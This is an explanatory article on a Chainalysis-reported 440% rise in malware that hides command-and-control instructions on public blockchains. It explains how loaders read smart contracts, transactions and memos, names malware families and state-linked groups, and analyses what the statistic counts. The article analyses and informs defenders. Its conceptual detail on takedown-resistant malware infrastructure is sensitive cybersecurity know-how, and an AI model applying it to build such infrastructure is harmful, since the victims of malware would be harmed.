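# The 440% rise in blockchain-assisted cyberattacks reported in September 2026, and the role of AI

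## What was reported in September 2026?

On 17 September 2026 Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, published a report on hackers who use public blockchains to pass instructions to malicious software. A public blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, is a shared ledger copied across many computers. Anyone can read it or pay a fee to add to it, but no single party can edit it. According to *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026), hackers were leaving instructions on such ledgers 440% more often than before, and state-backed groups, including North Korean and Iranian ones, accounted for most of the activity. Chainalysis also linked the rise to artificial intelligence, measuring it from the launch of powerful Chinese AI models that it described as placing no restrictions on generating malicious code. These models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download them, run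 them privately and modify them, though Chainalysis and much of the press call them "open-source".

A rise of 440% multiplies a number by 5.4. Here, roughly two recorded cases a day became eleven.

Matt Haldane covered the report for Bloomberg, and the insurance trade publication Claims Journal carried his story on 18 September as *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026). The story includes emailed answers from Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, and a comment from an outside specialist, Vitaly Kamluk of the consultancy TitanHex. The news site Wikitree published a Korean summary on 20 September, *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고*, by 채 (2026). TechRadar followed on 21 September with *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains*, by Udinmwen (2026), and the computing site Tom's Hardware on 29 September with *Blockchain-assisted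 cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors*, by Uko (2026). All of these articles repeat Chainalysis's count, so the number of articles doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

### Malware and takedowns

Malware is software that an attacker plants on a device to steal from it, spy on it or control it. It usually communicates with a computer that the attacker runs, sending back stolen data such as passwords and receiving new instructions. Security researchers call this computer a command-and-control server, or C2 server.

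In *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains*, an analysis for Cisco's security research group, Talos, Raghuprasad (2026) argues that a malware campaign depends on its link to that server, and that this link is also its most fragile part. In the simplest design, the attacker writes the server's address into the malware. Anyone who captures a copy can find the address and report it. This allows a takedown, in which the company hosting the server can discard all traffic bound for it, the registrar that sold the attacker a domain name can suspend the name, police can obtain a court order to seize the infrastructure, and security firms can add the address to blocklists that cut off many infected devices at once. Researchers sometimes also redirect the malware's traffic to their own server, which disrupts the operation and shows them which victims to warn.

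Defenders need to find only one such link, and attackers have spent decades trying to remove that advantage. Raghuprasad describes several of their attempts. Some malware computes hundreds or thousands of possible domain names from a shared mathematical seed and tries them until one responds, so blocking a single name achieves little. Defenders learned to work out the calculation and predict the names. Other attackers disguised their traffic as a visit to a reputable website on the same content delivery network, until the large cloud providers began requiring the visible destination to match the hidden one. Others had infected machines relay orders to one another instead of using a central server.

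Hiding instructions on a blockchain solves a practical problem for attackers and would appeal to them even without language models. 채 traces the practice back to 2013, when the operators of a large network of infected computers stored server names on a blockchain.

### Public blockchains and dead drops

The term "dead drop" comes from espionage. One person leaves a message or package at an agreed spot and another collects it later, so the two never meet. Chainalysis uses "blockchain dead drop" for malware instructions or code that an attacker leaves on a public blockchain for infected devices to collect. An older term, EtherHiding, means much the same thing. Google, whose analysts have investigated hackers using the method, defines EtherHiding as obscuring malicious code or data by placing it on a public blockchain.

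The attacker may store the current address of a C2 server, a link to more malware, or a piece of malicious code on the blockchain. The two main places to put it are a transaction, which normally records a payment but can also carry a little extra data, and a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain. A smart contract can hold data that its owner may update. Nobody can edit existing ledger entries, so the owner changes the data by adding a new entry. An infected device reads the latest value, while an investigator can still read all the earlier ones.

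Instructions stored on a blockchain are hard to take down because no hosting company has the only copy of the ledger and there is no domain name for a registrar to suspend. If the police seize a C2 server, the attacker can set up another and post its address, and the infected devices will find it the next time they check. Chainalysis says the danger lies in "greater campaign durability", not greater destructive power. Its summary also calls the technique "nearly impossible to seize or take down", which is a fair description of the stored instructions but not of the whole operation. As 채 notes, once the malware has collected what it needs, the rest of the attack takes place away from the blockchain. That part uses ordinary servers, which the police can still seize.

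The attackers paid a fee and wrote data to the blockchains, as any user may, and relied on the networks to keep it public and permanent, as they are designed to do. Chainalysis stressed that the attackers had not defeated the cryptography of Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Chain or Tron. A software patch would therefore not help, since there is no flaw to repair.

The first infection usually happens outside the blockchain. According to Jardine in Haldane's Claims Journal story, it often comes through conventional means such as malicious downloads or supply-chain attacks. In a supply-chain attack, a hacker adds malware to a trusted software package, and everyone who installs the package also installs the malware. The attacker's code is therefore already running on a device before the device reads from a blockchain. The victim doesn't need to own cryptocurrency, because anyone can read a public ledger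 without an account or coins. In one campaign that Google documented, hackers combined smart contracts with compromised WordPress websites.

### Chainalysis as a source

Chainalysis's business is identifying who is behind the transactions on a blockchain. In a document for the US House Financial Services Committee, Chainalysis (2021) described itself as "a data company" at its core. It explained that the ledger shows only one string of random numbers and letters transacting with another. These strings are addresses, and the company's data set matches them to real people and organisations. It sells software for following money across blockchains, tools for screening customers, and data feeds for detecting threats. On its website, the company advertises to police forces, tax agencies, banks, national security bodies and cybersecurity teams, and claims more than 1,500 customers.

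Few others hold data of this kind, which is a good reason to take the report seriously. But Chainalysis also has something to sell to its readers, and it profits from concern about the problem it measured. In the report's introduction, it argues that traditional threat-intelligence platforms can miss activity on blockchains, and that "blockchain intelligence", which is its product, can help close the gap. Its competitor TRM Labs makes a similar pitch in *Crypto crime*, where the term means combining raw blockchain data with outside information such as sanctions lists. This commercial interest doesn't show that the count is wrong.

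Outsiders could check part of this work more easily than they can check most security statistics. The ledgers are public, so anyone with a list of the entries that Chainalysis counted could confirm that each exists and see when the attacker made it. It is much harder to verify that an entry carries malware instructions and that a particular group put it there, because those judgements rest on the company's own labels, which change as its staff learn more. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency volume for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, because it had identified more criminal addresses in the year since the first estimate. Those figures concern money, not malware, but they show how much a Chainalysis total can depend on what the company has found by the day of publication.

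Google has described the technique from its own investigations, and Raghuprasad lists Bitcoin transactions, smart contracts, Tron wallets and notes attached to Solana transactions among the places where attackers now store their server addresses. But Chainalysis is the only source in the September coverage for the size of the increase. Haldane's story also reports that TRM Labs counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, a rise of roughly 150%. That count does not confirm the Chainalysis figure, because it covers hacks within the crypto industry, which can happen without a blockchain dead drop, while attacks that use one may target victims with no connection to the industry.

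### The headlines and the report

Chainalysis's headline named North Korea (DPRK) and Iran but did not mention AI: "DPRK and Iran are Leading a 5.2x Surge YoY in Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks". The 5.2x figure is a year-on-year comparison, over a slightly different period from the 440%. AI appears in the third point of the summary, where Chainalysis writes that dead drops have surged 440% "since the launch of" the Chinese models. Read literally, this places the rise after the models' release but leaves open whether the hackers used them.

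Claims Journal presents the sequence as cause and effect in its headline, "AI Fuels 440% Surge". The first sentence of the story is almost as firm, with open-source AI "making it easier for hackers to hide malicious code on blockchains". Chainalysis also encouraged this causal reading, though its summary stopped short of it. Haldane attributes to the company the view that the new models are allowing hackers to carry out attacks on a larger scale. According to 채, Chainalysis acknowledged that its measurements could not single out one model or establish that AI alone was responsible, but none of the headlines included that qualification.

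TechRadar made the strongest claim about AI's role. On Apple News, it ran Udinmwen's article under a title that included the words "unrestricted AI models have pushed these attacks up 440%", which attributes the entire increase to AI. Elsewhere, the same article appeared under the milder title "AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains", and under a third that does not mention AI.

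Tom's Hardware uses "driven by" for the Iranian and North Korean groups. The full headline of Uko's article uses the weaker phrase "linked to" for AI, which is closer to what Chainalysis wrote. "Driven by" is still slightly stronger than the underlying finding, because a group can account for most of an activity today without having caused most of its growth, although in this case the groups may well have done both.

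The 440% rise was in malicious writes, meaning recorded instances of an attacker putting malware instructions or code on a blockchain. Chainalysis's own headline wrongly refers to "cyberattacks", and both TechRadar and Tom's Hardware followed it in describing a surge in attacks. One write might serve thousands of infected devices, or none, and Jardine told Haldane that Chainalysis had not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money the victims lost. The Claims Journal headline refers instead to a surge in "hackers", but a single hacker can make many writes. Haldane's second paragraph correctly describes the 440% rise as an increase in "instances of malware instructions written into on-chain transactions and smart contracts".

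## How does malware get its instructions from a blockchain?

The malicious writes that Chainalysis counted are useful to an attacker only if an infected device can find and read them. A small program called a loader finds them. The loader causes little harm by itself, but it fetches the payload, the malicious code or encoded information that the attack needs next.

### One infection from start to finish

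Suppose a software developer downloads a free package in which an attacker has hidden a loader. The loader contains the location of a value on a public blockchain, a method for decoding the value, and the web address of at least one company that can look it up.

The loader needs that company because a program can't open a blockchain the way a browser opens a web page. To keep its own copy of the ledger, a device would have to join the network as a "node" and download everything first. In *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding*, a Google investigation, Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson (2025) point out that running a node takes a lot of computing resources, is slow to set up and leaves a traceable footprint. Neither of the two hacking groups they compared ran one.

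Both groups' malware used access providers, companies whose servers let software read a blockchain without keeping its own copy. A provider may offer an RPC (remote procedure call) endpoint, which accepts requests in the format that blockchain nodes use, or a web API, which has a simpler interface. Cryptocurrency wallets and apps rely on the same companies, so requests from malware don't stand out.

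The loader sends the provider a request that names the location. The provider's node looks up the value in its copy of the ledger and returns it, as it would for any customer. Which provider answers makes little difference, because they all read the same ledger. The cloud security company Netskope examined ChainDrop, an August 2026 attack in which hackers compromised more than 440 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. (This number is unrelated to the 440% rise.) ChainDrop's malware carried the addresses of three providers, so the attack still worked if one was offline or limiting requests.

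The returned value often looks like gibberish. Although Netskope found that some attackers store plain text, others use Base64, a standard way of writing any data in ordinary characters, and may also compress the data or scramble it with a key. Scrambling hides the content from people browsing the ledger, but it offers little protection once an analyst has a copy of the malware, because the loader must contain everything needed to unscramble it.

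In the simplest case, the decoded value is the current address of a C2 server. The device connects to it, and the attack then runs over the ordinary internet. Kojusner and colleagues followed one attack to this stage. A backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control, first reported the computer's name, the username, the operating system and the folder it was running in. It then waited for commands, which could include copying whole folders to the attacker. A separate component gathered saved passwords, payment cards and login cookies from web browsers, looked for cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, and uploaded what it found as a compressed file. The malware returns to the ledger only when it needs a new address or more code.

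Sometimes the loader sits on a website and runs in each visitor's browser. The campaign with hacked WordPress sites worked this way. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to UNC5142, Google's label for a financially motivated group. Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts für Blockchain-C&C* describes a case from May 2026 in which an office worker visited a legitimate leisure website that attackers had compromised. A script on the site read several smart contracts, detected whether the visitor used Windows or macOS, and displayed a deceptive prompt with a matching payload. The attackers could install their remote-control program only after the worker followed the prompt, so the browser had read from the blockchain before the computer was infected.

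### Transactions and smart contracts

A transaction is a single entry in the ledger. On Ethereum, it has a unique identifier and a data field that the sender can fill with anything. Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware, describes malware that uses an identifier to look up one particular transaction and fetch its payload. The attacker doesn't have to put a program on the blockchain, but can't edit the transaction afterwards, so malware that contains a fixed identifier will always receive the same payload.

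Attackers get around this by having the loader look up a wallet's recent transactions and read the newest one. They can then issue new instructions by sending another transaction. Kojusner and colleagues found malware that searched an Ethereum address in this way. The attackers had sent their transactions to a well-known "burn" address, which people use to destroy coins because nobody can spend from it. The recipient didn't matter because the malware needed only the data attached to the transactions.

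A smart contract keeps the same address when its owner updates the value it stores. The loader calls one of the contract's functions, and the node runs that function and returns the current value. According to Netskope, a single contract can have several functions that each return a different payload. The contract may do nothing else. In the case Trend Micro analysed, the contracts only supplied the data, and the script in the victim's browser sorted the visitors and displayed the fake prompt.

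Whether the attacker uses a wallet or a contract, one new ledger entry can redirect every infected device to a new server, because every copy of the loader checks the same place. A laptop that has been off for a week gets the new address when its owner turns it on. If the address were written into the malware instead, the attacker would need to send new software to every device, but would have lost contact with those devices when the old server went down.

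Updates are also cheap, at a few cents each according to Netskope. Kojusner and colleagues studied a contract on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that works much like Ethereum, and found that its owner had updated it more than 20 times in four months at an average cost of $1.37, or roughly $30 in total.

However, the ledger keeps a contract's old values, whereas overwriting a file on a private server leaves no public record. ChainDrop's operators have cleared their contract, so a loader that reads it now gets an empty response, but investigators can still look up what it held before. By comparing successive updates to the BNB Smart Chain contract, Kojusner and colleagues found that the attackers kept the same launching code but frequently replaced the payload it fetched.

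### Pointers and complete programs

Many dead drops hold only a pointer, a stored value that the malware uses to find where to look next. According to Netskope, the TroyDen malware reads a server's IP address in plain text from a contract on Polygon, another Ethereum-like blockchain. The DeadLock ransomware also uses a Polygon contract, but the stored value is a link to a relay for the messaging app Session. A pointer can also be the identifier of another transaction, and North Korean hackers have chained such pointers across several blockchains.

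Other attackers store the malicious program itself on the blockchain. Trend Micro reports that the attackers behind ClearFake, a campaign Google attributes to UNC5142, put an entire script into smart contracts. The contract returned the complete code and the victim's browser ran it, so the attackers needed no outside host for that step. Attackers can also split a program across several blockchain entries. Kojusner and colleagues found a backdoor in one Ethereum transaction and a password-stealing component in another.

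The choice affects what a takedown can achieve. If the dead drop holds only a pointer, seizing the server cuts off the infected devices until the attacker posts a new address. But no host can delete a whole program stored in the dead drop, so new victims can keep receiving it. Trend Micro says the technique eliminates domains, internet addresses and hosting companies, which are the easiest parts of a malware operation to disrupt. However, the attackers still used a Windows service, which Trend Micro recommends switching off, to load a later component from a remote computer. Defenders can target that computer in the usual way.

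Kojusner and colleagues similarly write that storing code in a contract "essentially turns the blockchain into a decentralized" C2 server. In the attacks described here, however, the blockchain replaced only the server's role in distributing instructions and code. A C2 server also receives stolen data, whereas an infected device that reads from a ledger sends nothing back through it. To reply on the blockchain, the malware would have to add its own entry, which would normally require a wallet with coins in it and would make the stolen data public.

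### Why reading is free and writing is not

When an access provider looks up a value, its node reads its own copy of the ledger. This doesn't change the ledger or require any work from other nodes, so the blockchain charges no fee for the lookup and keeps no record of it. Netskope notes that a read-only request to a contract leaves no trace on the blockchain of who made it. Someone studying the ledger can see that an attacker posted a server address, but not how many devices collected it.

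The provider receives the lookup request, and so does any equipment that monitors the device's network. A company could find the request in its own traffic records if it knew what to look for.

A write changes the shared ledger, so the other nodes have to accept and store it, and the network charges the sender a fee, known as gas on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The new entry records the time, the wallet that paid and the data. It doesn't show the wallet owner's name, but investigators can still learn from it. Trend Micro, for example, traced four ClearFake contracts to a single wallet, which had created the oldest of them almost a year before the analysis. The company concluded that this was a long-running campaign with regular maintenance.

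Those four contracts are also an exception to the rule about fees, because the attackers placed them on BNB Smart Chain's test network, a separate blockchain where developers try out programs before releasing them. Its coins have no monetary value and public websites give them away, so the attackers could write to the blockchain without spending money. But developers sometimes retire a test network, as Ethereum's have done with several of theirs, and a dead drop on it would then stop working. All four contracts were still active when Trend Micro published its analysis.

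### Variants on different blockchains

Malware that gets its instructions from a blockchain most often reads them from a smart contract on an Ethereum-type blockchain, according to Netskope. Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon all run the same kind of contract, so malware can send much the same request to any of them, changing only the provider and contract address. Cost is one reason to switch between them. Kojusner and colleagues observed attackers using a single transaction to move a download from Ethereum to BNB Smart Chain, where fees are lower.

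Netskope says that Solana has no equivalent request for reading arbitrary contracts, so attackers there use memos. A memo is a note attached to a transaction, like the reference line on a bank transfer. The loader requests a list of the wallet's recent transactions, then requests one of them in full and extracts its memo. The GlassWorm malware finds an encoded link to its server this way. Cisco Talos' *Using public blockchains for malware command and control*, a November 2026 podcast episode, covers another example on Solana, a remote-control program named Overlord whose server links are encrypted.

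TON, a blockchain associated with the messaging service Telegram, stores its own domain records in smart contracts. Netskope considers this the simplest variant. The malware makes a single web request to an access provider and receives an ordinary domain name, with nothing to decode. Two malware families, SalatStealer and TONResolver, use this method. When Netskope repeated TONResolver's lookup, it received a different domain from those in the first public report on the malware, which suggests that the attackers had updated the record.

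Any blockchain whose transactions accept custom data can hold a pointer, according to Ransom-ISAC, which describes examples on Tron and Aptos. In a reported case on Bitcoin, suspected Iranian hackers hid routing information in transactions.

In the summary line of the Tom's Hardware article, Uko lists "phantom wallets" as a hiding place alongside transactions and smart contracts. The term has no settled meaning in security research. Phantom is a popular wallet app, but Kojusner and colleagues list it among the wallets that malware tries to rob, not among the places where attackers store instructions. Uko may have meant an address that appears in the attackers' transactions but that they don't control. Examples include the burn address on Ethereum and the Bitcoin address in the Iranian case, which 채 says has no connection to the attackers. If that guess is right, the phrase describes the recipient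 of an ordinary transaction, not a third method of storage.

### Older ways of surviving a takedown

The older methods that Raghuprasad describes each left something for defenders to attack. If malware calculated its domain names, the attacker still had to register at least one of them, and the registrar could suspend it. Even before defenders had worked out the calculation, they could notice a device looking up hundreds of random-looking names, and companies use machine learning to spot such names in their network records. A loader that reads from a blockchain makes a request or two to a reputable company, and defenders have no list of names to predict.

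In peer-to-peer malware, infected machines relay orders to one another, and the network can repair itself when it loses some machines. But each machine has to know how to reach others and accept messages from them, so a researcher can run a captured copy, join the network and collect the addresses of other victims. In some designs, the researcher can also send them false information. Machines that use a blockchain dead drop don't need to contact one another, so an investigator can use a captured copy to find the instructions but not the other victims. The attacker also doesn't have to maintain a network, because the people who run the blockchain's nodes already maintain one for their own reasons.

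The closest earlier technique is the dead drop on an ordinary website, where malware looks up its server's address. Netskope's examples include Telegram channel descriptions, GitHub pages and "paste" sites, where anyone can post text. These sites gave attackers many of the same benefits, including free reads, quick updates and traffic to a respectable destination. But a company owned each site and could delete the post or close the account, while a blockchain has no such company. 채 says this kind of pressure led ClearFake's operators to move to smart contracts in 2023, as they tried to get around server blocking by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

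Netskope says smart contracts are replacing website dead drops, though attackers still combine the two. The security company Elastic investigated an attack in which Windows malware named PHANTOMPULSE found its server through Ethereum transaction data, while the macOS version had a Telegram dead drop as a backup.

Defenders have other ways to disrupt blockchain dead drops. The access provider can refuse the malware's request, and the C2 server is as easy to seize as before. The pointer is also public, so an analyst who extracts its location from one copy of the malware can keep checking it and find each new server as soon as the malware can. Netskope recommends monitoring the pointer this way and blocking the server addresses it reveals. Flaws in the lookup can also help defenders. Elastic found one in PHANTOMPULSE's method that would let responders take over the infected devices.

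## What does the 440% figure count?

The 440% figure compares the daily average of malicious writes in two periods.

### From two writes a day to eleven

채 reports that attackers made an average of 2.06 writes a day in the earlier period and 11.1 in the later one. The later average is 5.39 times the earlier one, an increase of 439%, which rounds to 440%. Haldane's Claims Journal story gives only the rounded averages, two and eleven, which would produce a rise of 450%. 채's Korean article is a secondary account, but its more exact numbers round to Haldane's and reproduce the published percentage, so they are probably right.

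The headline of the Chainalysis report uses the other figure, a 5.2-fold year-on-year increase, which is a rise of 420%. According to 채, the news site BlockchainReporter gave 420% for the past year and 440% for the period since the Chinese models. 채's own subheading, however, attaches the 440% to "a year", and the "fivefold" in Uko's headline fits both figures, because 5.2 and 5.4 both round to five.

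Both figures come from the same data, so the second doesn't corroborate the first. If both comparisons end at 11.1 writes a day, the 420% rise started from about 2.13 a day a year earlier (11.1 divided by 5.2), and the 440% rise started from about 2.06. That gap of roughly one write every two weeks would account for the whole difference between the two percentages.

The percentage is large partly because the starting number was small. Chainalysis found that writes rose from 2.06 to 11.1 a day, an increase of about nine. Over a full year, those rates would come to about 750 and 4,050 writes.

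### The time window

Haldane reports that writes averaged two a day before the Chinese models came out in the middle of 2025, and that they rose 440% "in less than a year". Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, dates the rise from July 2025, but Chainalysis published its report more than a year later, on 17 September 2026. Both descriptions can be right only if the data end around the middle of 2026.

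They may well do so. The latest breakdown by attacker type that 채 relays is for the second quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. A period that began during July 2025 and ended on that date would be just under a year long. Neither 채 nor Haldane gives the final day of the data, so the end date is an inference.

It is also unclear whether 11.1 writes a day is the average for the whole later period or only for its most recent part. If it covers the whole period and the rate climbed steadily from two a day, attackers would have been making about 20 writes a day by the end. If it covers only the last few months, attackers reached 11.1 a day recently, and the year's total was well below 4,050.

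The 440% figure also depends on the length of the earlier period. Suppose attackers made one write a day throughout 2024 and four a day in the first half of 2025. The average for those 18 months would be two a day, although the rate had already reached four before the models came out. A rise from four to eleven is 175%, not 440%. The year-on-year figure would be evidence against such an early increase if it compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, because the rate in that earlier quarter would then have been close to two. It would be weaker evidence if it compares longer periods.

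### Writes, attacks and victims

Attackers write data to a blockchain to prepare or maintain an operation. The attack on a person happens when a loader runs on that person's device. It may fail, and even if it succeeds, the malware may find nothing worth stealing. The number of writes therefore does not measure the number of attacks, victims, thefts or losses, and no fixed rate converts it into any of them.

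Nine operators who each updated one record a day would produce almost exactly the increase that Chainalysis found, and so would one operator who updated nine records a day. They could do this without infecting any new devices, for example by moving the devices they already controlled to a different server every morning. The owner of the BNB Smart Chain contract that Google's analysts studied updated it about once every six days. At that pace, it would take more than 50 such contracts to add nine writes a day.

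The count can also be low when an operation is very large. SiteGuarding's *Cybercriminals Weaponize Blockchain Technology to Hide Malware Distribution Networks* reports that Google linked about 14,000 compromised web pages to one operation between late 2024 and mid-2025. The operation used hacked WordPress sites to spread password-stealing programs for Windows and macOS. Most or all of that period falls before the rise, when Chainalysis was finding about two writes a day across every group it tracked. At that rate, there would be about 430 writes in seven months. The number of compromised pages doesn't measure victims either, since a page may have thousands of visitors or none, but 14,000 pages could expose many people to the malware.

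Writes can even increase because defenders are shutting down more servers. An attacker whose server stays online for a year may need to post its address only once, but if a hosting company shuts the server down every week, the attacker has to post 52 addresses to keep control of the same devices. Some of the extra writes could be replacement addresses, but the published averages don't separate these from new operations.

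Haldane reports that Chainalysis tracked neither successful attacks nor losses, and the blockchain would not provide either number. Reading data from a blockchain leaves no record on it, so counting infected devices would require records from access providers, data from a seized C2 server, or reports from victims. Stolen passwords and documents leave no trail on the blockchain either. Stolen cryptocurrency does, and Chainalysis is well placed to follow it, but someone would still have to connect a particular theft to a particular infection.

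So the figure doesn't show that five times as many people are being hacked this way. The number of victims may have risen by more, by less, or not at all.

### Split payloads and multiple blockchains

Attackers can also change the number of writes by storing the same material differently. If they split a program into ten pieces and put each in its own transaction, the ledger gains ten entries where one might have been enough. An operation that stores pointers on several blockchains needs at least one write on each. 채 describes a North Korean operation that uses Tron, with Aptos as a fallback, to direct devices to BNB Smart Chain. Setting it up takes at least three writes.

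Some criminals rent out this infrastructure, which further complicates the count. In one reported case, a single wallet managed several contracts and assigned different ones to different customers or campaigns. If the owner moved all the customers to a new server, each contract might need its own update, and a single decision would then appear as several writes.

How much this matters depends on the counting rules. Chainalysis could count ten pieces of one program as ten writes or as one. It could include the entry that creates a contract, or only later changes to the stored value. It could also include or exclude test networks, where writing is free and attackers have less reason to limit their writes. Neither the summary of the report nor Haldane's story explains these choices. If attackers' habits had stayed the same, the choices would have little effect on the percentage rise, since a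 rule that doubles both averages leaves it unchanged. But if more attackers now split their payloads or use several blockchains, the number of writes will have grown faster than the number of operations.

### The effect of better detection

Chainalysis can count only the writes that it recognises as malicious, and attackers can hide them in many places. On 29 September, 12 days after the report came out, the Russian-language news article *Ethereum стал тайником для управляющих серверов хакеров КНДР* (Antipov, 2026) described North Korean hackers encoding a server's address and port number in the recipient address of an Ethereum transaction, which normally identifies who is being paid. An analyst who searched only the attached data would miss it. We don't know whether Chainalysis included such transactions, but a company that learns of a new hiding place will find more writes the next time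 it looks, even if attackers have done nothing new.

Statistics on cryptocurrency crime can rise because detection has improved, which is a familiar problem. A Thomson Reuters analysis of how investigators trace such crime took an increase in the recorded total as a sign that the industry had become better at identifying it. In its 2025 crime report, Chainalysis told readers to expect its own estimates of illicit payments to keep rising for the same reason. Since 2020, its annual estimates had grown by an average of 25% from one report to the next.

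The problem is smaller for malicious writes because the ledger is permanent. Once analysts identify a contract, they can count everything its owner ever stored there, so a late discovery adds to the earlier average as well as the later one. However, analysts often find contracts by examining malware that is currently infecting people. They are less likely to notice a dead drop that someone used for a few weeks in 2024 and then abandoned than one in use today. Missing such contracts would make the earlier average too low and exaggerate the rise. The most recent writes also take time to find, which would make the later average too low and hide part of the rise. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

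Chainalysis's estimate of illicit payments in 2023 almost doubled within a year of publication. If its earlier average for malicious writes also doubled, to 4.12 a day, and the later one stayed at 11.1, the rise would shrink from 440% to about 170%. The rise would disappear completely only if the company had missed more than four out of every five writes in the earlier period. That is conceivable for a technique that few people were looking for, but separate evidence indicates that part of the growth is real. Google has tracked one North Korea-linked group, UNC5342, using blockchains to deliver malware since February 2025, and a new user like this adds writes regardless of how well analysts search. The increase is probably real and large, but its exact size is much less certain.

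### Which campaigns and blockchains are included

The web page that carries the report credits Chainalysis with identifying more than 15 campaigns. According to the page, the company tracks dead drops on five major blockchains and in more than ten named malware families. A campaign is a sustained operation by one attacker or group, while a family is a set of related versions of one program. Several campaigns can use the same family, particularly when criminals rent it out, so the campaign and family totals don't conflict.

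If 15 campaigns were all active at once, 11.1 writes a day would average about five a week for each. The real distribution is probably very uneven, so the count is sensitive to what a few busy operators do. One group that automated its updates and began posting several times a day could noticeably raise the overall average.

Security researchers have documented dead drops on at least eight blockchains. If Chainalysis's count covers only the five, it leaves out at least three of these and would underestimate the total number of malicious writes. The effect on the trend is less certain. If attackers moved from a blockchain that the company follows to one that it doesn't, their later writes would be missing from the count, while a move in the opposite direction would look like new activity.

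### The share of state-backed groups

Chainalysis writes in its summary that nation-state attackers "now represent the majority" of dead-drop activity. By the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of the activity that Chainalysis newly observed each quarter, and state-linked groups accounted for about half of all the activity it had tracked. In early 2024 their share had been negligible.

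These shares differ because one covers recent writes and the other appears to cover all writes so far. As an example with invented totals, suppose Chainalysis had tracked 3,000 writes by the end of March 2026, and state-backed groups had made 1,330 of them, or 44%. A quarter at 11.1 writes a day adds about 1,000 more. If state-backed groups made 670 of the new writes, or two-thirds, they would have made 2,000 of all 4,000, or half. Any group that starts late and grows quickly will have a larger share of new activity than of the accumulated total.

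The difference in wording doesn't explain the gap, because "state-linked" could include countries other than North Korea and Iran, which on its own should make the second share larger, not smaller. "Majority" in the summary therefore fits recent activity better than the full record, where the share is only about half. Haldane's story says state-backed groups "now account for the majority", which is accurate if "now" refers to the latest quarters.

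These shares can also be used to estimate how much of the increase came from state-backed groups, if "activity" means writes and the average of 11.1 a day applies to the second quarter of 2026. Two-thirds of 11.1 is 7.4 writes a day, which leaves 3.7 for everyone else. If criminals made all 2.06 daily writes in the earlier period, their activity still grew by about 80%, and state-backed groups added 7.4 of the nine additional daily writes, or about four-fifths of the increase. If state-backed groups had already made half of the earlier writes, they would account for about 70% of the increase. On those assumptions, the headlines that said Iranian and North Korean groups were driving the surge were right about writes, but there is still no comparable breakdown for victims.

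Attribution adds some uncertainty because Chainalysis has to link each wallet to a government using evidence such as the malware that reads the entry or the source of the money that paid the fee. Linking one busy wallet to the wrong group would change the shares but not the total.

### Comparison with other counts

Another organisation could best check the figure by counting malicious writes on the same blockchains over the same months. The other available figures measure different things. The count of 14,000 compromised pages covers one operation and ends around the time the rise begins, so it can't show whether the technique became more common afterwards. TRM Labs counted an average of slightly more than one cryptocurrency hack a day in the first half of 2026. That count grew much less than the number of writes did, but a single dead drop can contribute dozens of writes without ever leading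 to a cryptocurrency hack.

Raghuprasad's account for Cisco Talos, whose main business isn't selling blockchain tracing, is good evidence that the technique has spread beyond one group or one ledger, but it doesn't establish a rate of growth.

Another analyst with the list of entries behind the 440% figure could count each split program once, combine updates made by the same operator on the same day, and recalculate the rise. If the rise stayed near fivefold, changes in how attackers store their data would be unlikely to explain it. If it fell sharply, much of the reported surge would reflect the same operators making more entries.

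## How do Russia-linked and other criminal groups use it?

Criminals were using public blockchains to direct malware about twelve years before the rise that Chainalysis measured. The early cases used blockchains without smart contracts, and several involved botnets, which are networks of infected devices that one operator controls, often to send spam or install other malware.

### From Necurs to smart contracts

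In 2013, the operators of the Necurs botnet stored the domain names of their C2 servers on Namecoin, an offshoot of Bitcoin that lets people register internet names without a registrar. In 2019, the operators of another botnet, Glupteba, wrote data to Bitcoin itself, in a field called OP_RETURN that lets a sender attach a short note to a transaction. This history comes from 채, who cites security-industry reports summarised by BlockchainReporter.

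In September 2019, researchers at the security company Check Point found a similar program. *Pony's C&C servers hidden inside the Bitcoin blockchain* (Eisenkraft and Olshtein, 2019) describes a new version of Redaman, banking malware dating back to 2015 that attackers spread through phishing campaigns aimed mostly at Russian speakers. The new version followed a chain of Bitcoin transactions to find its C2 server. Eisenkraft and Olshtein had already seen other malware use Bitcoin for this purpose.

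Criminals began using smart contracts later. *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, dates the first disclosure of EtherHiding to October 2023. It describes Smargaft, a botnet that can flood websites with traffic, run commands on infected devices and let its users hide behind those devices' internet connections. It calls Smargaft the first botnet seen using such technology, which can only be true of smart contracts, since Necurs and Glupteba had used blockchains years earlier.

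### ClearFake and the fake Chrome update

The best-known early user of smart contracts was ClearFake, a campaign that Google attributes to UNC5142. Magee and colleagues found that the group reached its victims by breaking into websites that ran vulnerable versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, or vulnerable add-ons for it. The group seemed to accept any site it could break into, regardless of industry or country. It then added a short script to the site's files or database.

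When someone opened a hacked page, the script fetched more code from a contract on BNB Smart Chain and displayed a fake Google Chrome update notice. If the visitor clicked "Update Chrome", the page downloaded malware. The attack relied on visitors trusting the site enough to click, so it didn't need a flaw in Chrome.

The contract let the attackers change the fake notice or the download without editing the hacked pages again. Otherwise, they might have had to go back into thousands of pages, some of which the owners might have fixed by then.

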